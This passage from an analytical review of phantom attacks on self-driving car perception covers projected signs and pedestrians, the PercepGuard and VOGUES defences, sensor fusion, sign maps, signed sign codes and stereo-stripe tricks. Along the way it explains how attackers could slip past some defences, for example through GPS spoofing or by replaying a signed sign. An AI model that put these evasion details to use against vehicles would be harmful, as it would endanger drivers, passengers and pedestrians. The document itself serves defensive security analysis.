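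A stop sign shown for 400 milliseconds provides much less movement to examine. A car at 60 km/h travels 6.7 metres in that time. Suppose the sign is 60 cm wide, 50 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side, and the camera spreads 1,280 pixels over a 50-degree view. While the sign is visible, its width grows from about 16 pixels to 19, and it moves about 13 pixels outwards. Any stationary object of that size in the same place would produce the same boxes, and an error of a pixel or two in each box would make even this small change hard to measure.

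The display lasts 12 frames at 30 frames a second, more than PercepGuard's minimum of five. At the test videos' rate of five frames a second, it would last only two frames.

Showing the sign for longer would not make it easier to identify as fake. A billboard stands still, as a real stop sign does, so extra frames would only show the "sign" moving across the camera's view as a real one would. PercepGuard's test is better suited to the altered lottery advertisement. On the back of a bus, that advertisement would show a speed-limit sign travelling along the road, and it would stay in view for as long as the car followed.

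A false pedestrian may have to stay visible for longer than a false stop sign, because a sign can stop the car without any predicted movement. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, an attack on the software that predicts movement must reliably produce an error in every frame, and the error must change over time. An attacker who wants the car to predict that a pedestrian will step into its path therefore has to show a long, believable walk, which gives PercepGuard more to check.

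### Looking for an object's parts

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) based *VOGUES* on the idea that a visible person should have a head, a torso and limbs, and a visible car should have wheels and bumpers. They designed it mainly to counter attacks on tracking. In one such attack, a computed pattern moves a pedestrian's bounding box to the side of the road, so the car treats its path as clear. In another, the pattern makes all the boxes disappear.

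VOGUES first crops each person or vehicle from the frame. A pose-estimation network then finds key points on it, such as a person's joints or a car's wheels and licence plate, and VOGUES draws a box around those points. It compares this box with the tracker's box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 high and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, the result is 16,000/24,000, or 0.67. At 40 pixels apart, it falls to 12,000/28,000, or 0.43.

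The researchers set the threshold at 0.5, so the boxes in the example match at 20 pixels apart but not at 40. VOGUES then tries to pair every tracked object with exactly one set of parts, and raises an alarm if any object or set is left unpaired. After a successful match, a recurrent network compares the parts with what it predicted from earlier frames. A pedestrian who suddenly bends into an impossible posture triggers an alarm even if the boxes match.

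When attackers did not know about the defence, VOGUES caught at least 99.49% of digitally added attacks on images and videos. In physical tests, it caught every attack involving pedestrians and about 91% of those involving vehicles. It raised false alarms in 1.78% of ordinary driving samples and 2.98% of surveillance samples. Muller and colleagues give an overall false-alarm rate of 3.29%, but a combined rate cannot be higher than both of its parts. Weighted by the number of samples, it should be about 2.3%.

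Muller and colleagues also compared VOGUES with three earlier defences at detecting stop signs that an attack had caused to be misclassified as pedestrians. Two of the earlier defences were SCEME, which compares an object with the rest of the scene, and KEMLP, which applies logical rules, for example that a stop sign must be octagonal.

| Defence | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
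| PercepGuard | 99% | 5% |
| VOGUES | 98.48% | 1.78% |
| KEMLP | 93.75% | 0% |
| SCEME | 81.67% | 8.33% |

All the attacks in this comparison changed the label of a real object, whereas in a phantom attack the label correctly describes the picture. An octagonal picture of a stop sign satisfies KEMLP's shape rule, just as a real sign does. PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning to detect and correct wrong labels, so it is not directly aimed at phantoms either.

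### Attackers who know about VOGUES

To evade VOGUES, an attacker has to move or hide an object's parts along with its tracking box, and keep the parts in a natural posture. When Muller and colleagues could alter the digital image without limit, they always managed this, but the changes were conspicuous, with the average pixel changing by 127 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The paper describes this as making the pattern 49.9% stronger than one that ignores VOGUES, while its abstract gives a figure of 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking. The 49.9% is probably instead the average change as a share of the full brightness range, since 127.27/255 is also 49.9%.

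In simulation, confining the changes to surfaces that a projector could reach lowered the attack's success rate by only 15 percentage points, because VOGUES caught 10% of the attacks and another 5% failed on their own. However, the simulated projector had unlimited power. With a real projector, VOGUES caught every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker.

### A phantom has all its parts

Phantoms avoid this difficulty completely. Muller and colleagues say that VOGUES cannot detect creation attacks and cite the Ben-Gurion phantoms as the reason. They modelled VOGUES on human perception, and a phantom can look realistic to a person.

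In one example from the VOGUES paper, an attacker moves a real pedestrian's tracking box to the side of the road and projects a picture of a pedestrian there, so that the box contains a matching set of body parts. VOGUES still raises an alarm, but only because the real pedestrian's head, torso and limbs remain in the road with no box around them. This check can't catch a pedestrian projected where there is no real one, because no body parts are left without a box.

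The walking pedestrian on the wall would therefore pass. The picture has a head, a torso and limbs, and they move naturally from frame to frame because the attacker recorded a real walk. Leaves or bricks might hide an elbow or a foot, but VOGUES accepts figures with missing parts, since real people are often partly hidden. A figure stretched across the asphalt could look distorted enough to trigger the posture check, depending on the car's position.

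The researchers built VOGUES for people and vehicles, so it would first need a definition of a stop sign's parts. They suggest using the corners for traffic signs. But a faithful picture has every corner in the right place, and a rigid sign has no posture that could look unnatural. The system ran at 23 frames a second on a laptop, so it could examine about nine frames in 400 milliseconds, but each would show the same complete sign. Adding the pole to the definition would not help for long, since the attacker could include a pole in the picture.

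### A sign that vanishes

The strongest clue that a stop sign is a split-second phantom is how it disappears. A real sign leaves the camera's view at the edge of the picture or behind another object, such as a lorry, whereas a phantom shown on a billboard vanishes in the middle of the view with nothing in front of it. Neither PercepGuard nor VOGUES uses this clue, although a tracker already has most of the information needed to check for it.

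The check could work only after the car had accepted the sign, but that may be soon enough. Suppose the car in the earlier example accepts the stop sign after 400 milliseconds, 43 metres before it, and begins to brake at the 3.2 metres per second squared needed to stop at the sign. If the car takes another 400 milliseconds to establish that the sign has vanished, it will have slowed by less than 5 km/h and can release the brakes.

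The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in production cars has a good reason behind it, because a car that discarded every sign it stopped detecting would sometimes fail to respond to a real one. The software would have to distinguish a sign that has gone from one that the detector has missed, for instance by checking whether the surrounding billboard is still clearly visible. This would not help against the walking pedestrian, because an attacker can keep projecting the figure until the car has stopped.

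## Checking the camera against depth sensors, maps and signed signs

A pedestrian projected onto the road is only light, so radar and LiDAR should detect no object where the camera detects a person. A car could use that mismatch to reject the phantom. But in 2020 a Tesla Model X braked for a projected pedestrian even though it had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors.

Nassi and colleagues believe the camera's detection was enough under the "better safe than sorry" policy they inferred from the car's behaviour. Another plausible explanation is that the other sensors had too little information about a spot well ahead of the car to contradict the camera. Ultrasonic sensors on cars reach only a few metres, and radar has a lower resolution than cameras or LiDAR, as *The Next Frontier in AV Security* notes.

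Running the test with the radar on and then off could have shown whether the radar made any difference. EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* reports that Tesla later released software that disabled the front radar on some Model S cars, so this comparison was possible in principle, though on a different model.

### One sensor or both

A designer can make the car act when either the camera or the depth sensor reports an object, or only when both do. Suppose the camera misses 10% of real pedestrians, the depth sensor misses 5%, and the misses are independent.

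| The car acts if | Pedestrian projected on an open road | Real pedestrians the car misses |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an object | The car brakes | 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) |
| Both sensors report an object | The car drives on | 14.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) |

The second rule stops the phantom but misses 29 times as many real people. The first rule lets through phantoms and every false alarm from the depth sensor. Traditional low-resolution radar produces many false alarms and can make a car brake needlessly, according to WardsAuto's *Countering the ‘Phantom Braking’ Phenomenon*, which recommends high-resolution imaging radar instead.

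A car can also weigh the evidence instead of applying a fixed rule. An empty radar or LiDAR reading should count for less the more often that sensor misses real people. If the camera alone gives a 90% chance that a person is real, the odds are 9 to 1. When a radar that misses 30% of people and never detects a projection finds nothing, the odds fall to 9 × 0.3, or 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance. If the sensor is instead a LiDAR that misses only 1% of people, the chance falls to about 8%.

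Even 8% is well above the 0.1% braking threshold in the earlier Tesla example. Two empty LiDAR sweeps in a row would bring the probability just below that threshold if the misses were independent, but a dark coat that reflects too little laser light in one sweep will probably do the same in the next. "Better safe than sorry" is therefore a sensible policy for a car with weak depth sensors, and a good LiDAR makes it less necessary.

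### Phantoms on solid surfaces

Requiring the camera and LiDAR to agree works best against a figure projected onto open asphalt. If an attacker projects the pedestrian onto a wall, LiDAR finds something solid there, so the car also has to compare shapes. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and the car then pairs a camera box with a LiDAR box if they overlap enough. A figure 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres high covers only about 3% of a wall 10 metres wide and 3 metres high, so the two boxes would not match.

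Early fusion combines the sensor data before a network detects objects. The network learns during training how much weight to give each sensor, so its designers may not be able to say in advance how it will handle a conflict between them. If the training data contained no phantoms, the network is unlikely to have learned to flag a person who appears in the camera image but not in the depth data.

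Road signs are harder to check because LiDAR, like GhostBusters' depth network, has difficulty with a real sign fixed flat to a wall. In their 2019 paper on the Mobileye unit, Nassi and colleagues suggested making real signs three-dimensional so that LiDAR could recognise them. An attacker could build a three-dimensional copy, but would have to go to the site and leave it there.

Lane lines are too flat to check by height, but a LiDAR also records how strongly each point reflects its laser, and road paint usually reflects more than asphalt does. In principle, a LiDAR could therefore reject a projected line that changes only the visible light on the road. It would help less against a false line made with reflective tape.

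### Cars that have only cameras

A car without depth sensors can't make any of these comparisons. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, the trade publication Just Auto reported in March 2026. It removed the ultrasonic sensors a year after the radar, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. NHTSA now says Full Self-Driving (FSD) "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras", in a statement quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

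In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis of whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time. Its earlier investigation found that the cameras' performance "degrades significantly" in glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. In several of the crashes under review, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Just Auto. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, citing the news site Electrek, reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars in the United States.

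The cameras in these crashes missed real vehicles, which is the opposite of the error a phantom attack causes. Both errors are harder to correct without a second kind of sensor. EVKX argues that removing radar can still be rational if the maker validates the remaining system, but that this doesn't prove the radar added nothing useful.

Tesla has also extended the camera-only design to a driverless vehicle. Its Cybercab has eight cameras and no LiDAR or radar, whereas Waymo's robotaxis carry both, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the Cybercab entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 without a conventional steering wheel or pedals. If a phantom stopped one, a passenger would have no accelerator to press, unlike the driver of a Model X.

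Other companies use more kinds of sensor but still give the camera the main role. Mobileye's *Three reasons camera-first ADAS enables scalable automated driving* states that much of the company's driver-assistance technology begins with a camera, although the company also combines its products with LiDAR and radar. A car that has radar therefore doesn't necessarily use it to reject the camera's detections.

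### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Cameras can measure depth themselves. GhostBusters used the movement between frames, and a stereo system uses two cameras side by side. The same object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains that its distance is inversely proportional to that difference, called the disparity:

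distance = f × b / disparity

Here f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, an object with a disparity of 20 pixels is 15 metres away.

The software finds the disparity by matching each point in one image with the same point in the other. On a surface with regular stripes, several positions match almost equally well. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C is the mismatch at point x for a disparity of d, s is the spacing of the stripes and n is any whole number. If the stripes in the example repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 15, 20 and 25 pixels all look plausible. They correspond to distances of 20, 15 and 12 metres.

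The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments that exploited this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system calculated that part of the patterned vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

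Even without an attacker, a striped fence can cause the same error. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but *DepthVanish* shows that its design also matters. When its researchers simply repeated a pattern within a small patch 7 metres away, the software still estimated the distance at 7.1 metres. They then optimised the gaps within the pattern.

The Florida result concerns the distance to a real vehicle, so it is not strictly a phantom attack. But it weakens the idea that a camera-only car could reliably detect phantoms by measuring depth with the same cameras. An attacker might add repeated lines to a flat picture to make part of it seem to stand out from the wall, although the university's account describes no such test. Regular stripes could also confuse depth estimates from a single moving camera, because those estimates rely on matching points between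 images too.

Rampazzi's team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, it changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and keep the system from choosing a wrong depth. It also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested this approach in simulations and on a real vehicle. A car that marks a striped area as uncertain avoids a false measurement, but it still needs other evidence to decide whether to brake.

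### False evidence in two sensors

An attacker could try to deceive both the camera and the depth sensor. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated such an attack by editing 400 street scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. They did not build equipment to carry out the attack.

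A pre-trained early-fusion system then searched the scenes for objects. The researchers counted a success if the system reported the right kind of object in the intended place with a score above 0.5. It did so in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for the 200 false cars and 83% for the 200 false pedestrians, a difference that could be due to chance.

Among the accepted phantoms, cars had an average score of 0.75 and pedestrians had a median of 0.56, so Khan and Hasan's description of the scores as alarmingly high fits the cars better. A threshold of 0.56 would have rejected about half of the accepted phantom pedestrians and cut their success rate to roughly 42%, but it would also have rejected some real pedestrians.

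The experiment also does not show how much it mattered that the sensors agreed. The system used PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in LiDAR points, and in one example the researchers attribute a phantom pedestrian to the added points. They did not report testing false images or false LiDAR data separately, so the points alone might have fooled the system almost as often as the two together.

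A real attack would be much harder because both false signals would have to reach a moving car at nearly the same time and stay aligned as its viewpoint changed. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that their simulation does not capture sensor noise, changing light or the difficulty of synchronising the equipment. Each test also used a single scene, so tracking software had no chance to reject an object that flickered or jumped.

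The study shows that agreement between sensors is not proof that an object exists. Fusion may still help against phantoms, because someone with only an ordinary projector and a picture can fool the camera but not the other sensors. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* found that only a few of the 48 studies it reviewed had examined attacks on fusion, so it remains uncertain how hard fusion is to defeat in practice.

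### Asking for evidence from outside the car

A car on today's roads usually has no third party to confirm that a stop sign detected by its camera exists. Ben Nassi calls this a "validation gap", according to ITS International's *'Phantom’ menace endangers AV passengers, says study*. Three kinds of outside evidence could help, but none covers every phantom.

| Source of evidence | Signs | Lane lines | Pedestrians |
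|---|---|---|---|
| Map database | Yes, if the map is current | Yes, with a detailed lane map and a precise position | No |
| Signed codes on signs | Yes, if every real sign has a code | No | No |
| Radio messages | Yes, near equipped signs | Sometimes, from vehicles or roadside units | Sometimes, from an observer with a clear view |

### Maps of signs and lanes

A car with a sign map compares each sign it detects with the map's entries for the car's position and direction of travel. This check could have rejected the 90 km/h sign that the Ben-Gurion team projected on a street with a 30 km/h limit. It could also reject a stop sign on a billboard, whether an attacker or an advertiser put it there.

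Temporary roadworks are a serious problem for map checks, because their signs are real and important but may not be on the map. If a map lacks 1% of real signs, a car that passes 1,000 real signs a day and ignores any that are not on the map will ignore ten a day. At the 0.02% false positive rate estimated earlier for GhostBusters, the car would reject one real sign every five days.

The car could accept unlisted signs that lower the speed limit and reject those that raise it. Roadworks usually lower the limit, so this rule would avoid many dangerous mistakes while still rejecting the projected 90 sign. An attacker could still slow cars with a false 30 sign, and if the car also accepted unlisted stop signs, it would obey the phantom one on the billboard.

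Nassi and colleagues suggested that a navigation app such as Waze could build the sign database from drivers' reports. Their version needs an internet connection for updates and is open to cyberattacks. Automatic reports could also add phantoms to the database. A billboard that fools every passing car would produce many consistent reports from one place, just as a real sign does. A split-second phantom would be easier to reject, because only a few cars would report it while many others detected nothing.

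An attacker can defeat the map check by sending false satellite-positioning signals that make the car look up the wrong road. The attacker could then project a sign that exists at the false position. This takes more equipment than a plain phantom attack, and the car might detect the false position if it also compared its position with its recent movement.

Using a lane map requires a much more accurate position. On a road with 3.5-metre lanes, a 3-metre error can put the car in the wrong lane on the map. Some automated vehicles combine satellite positioning with motion sensors to locate themselves to within centimetres, according to *The Next Frontier in AV Security*. With that accuracy, a map could show that a projected line leads into oncoming traffic. But the map could also conflict with real temporary lines that guide cars around roadworks.

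### Codes that prove who issued a sign

The 2019 Mobileye paper also proposed printing a QR code on every road sign. The code would contain the sign's type, coordinates and a digital signature. The road authority would calculate the signature from the type and coordinates with a secret key, and the car would check it with a matching public key. Changing a 30 to a 90 would make the signature invalid, and an attacker without the secret key could not calculate a new one.

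An attacker could still photograph a real sign, including its code, and project the image elsewhere. The signature would remain valid because the message had not changed. The coordinates are meant to prevent this, since they would not match the car's position. False positioning signals could make them match, as Nassi and colleagues acknowledge. A copy projected close to the original sign might also pass if the car allowed for ordinary positioning errors.

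The camera may also read the code too late. A QR code that holds about 80 bytes, enough for a short message and a common type of signature, has 37 small squares along each side. At two pixels per square, the camera needs 74 pixels across the code. If the code is 30 cm wide and the camera spreads 1,280 pixels over a 50-degree view, the car has to be within about 6 metres. At 50 km/h, it covers that distance in 0.43 seconds. A sharper camera or a larger code would help, but dirt and motion blur would make the code harder to read.

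Slow deployment is a deeper weakness. As long as some real signs have no code, a car designed to be cautious has to obey signs without codes, so an attacker can project one of those. The protection becomes strong only when a road authority has replaced every sign in an area and cars have data showing where that area begins. Roadwork crews would also need a way to issue signed codes for temporary signs at short notice.

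### Messages from vehicles and roadside units

A sign or traffic light with a transmitter could send its instruction to the car by radio, and other vehicles could report their position, speed and braking. In 2019, Nassi and colleagues expected projected signs to become irrelevant once cars received instructions by radio. By January 2020, they had concluded that vehicle communication would give attackers fewer opportunities but would not eliminate phantom attacks.

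A car can ignore a projected stop sign only if it knows that a real one would have sent a message. If the road has no transmitters, or one is broken, a missing message doesn't show that the sign is fake. Attackers could also jam the signals or imitate a transmitter. Digital signatures would make messages harder to fake, but they would not prevent jamming.

Messages from roadside units and other vehicles could help a car check whether a pedestrian is real, which maps and signed signs cannot do. A roadside unit with LiDAR could report that nobody is standing where an approaching car's camera detects a person. A vehicle ahead could report that it had just followed the real lane past a projected one. But pedestrians do not generally carry transmitters, so a car should not keep driving just because the person it detects sends no message.

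A report from another car is useful only if that car has better or different evidence. Two camera-only cars travelling in the same direction could both detect a projected pedestrian, and each would wrongly confirm the other's detection. The second car would help more if it had LiDAR or approached from the side, where a figure drawn to look upright from the first car's position would look stretched across the road.
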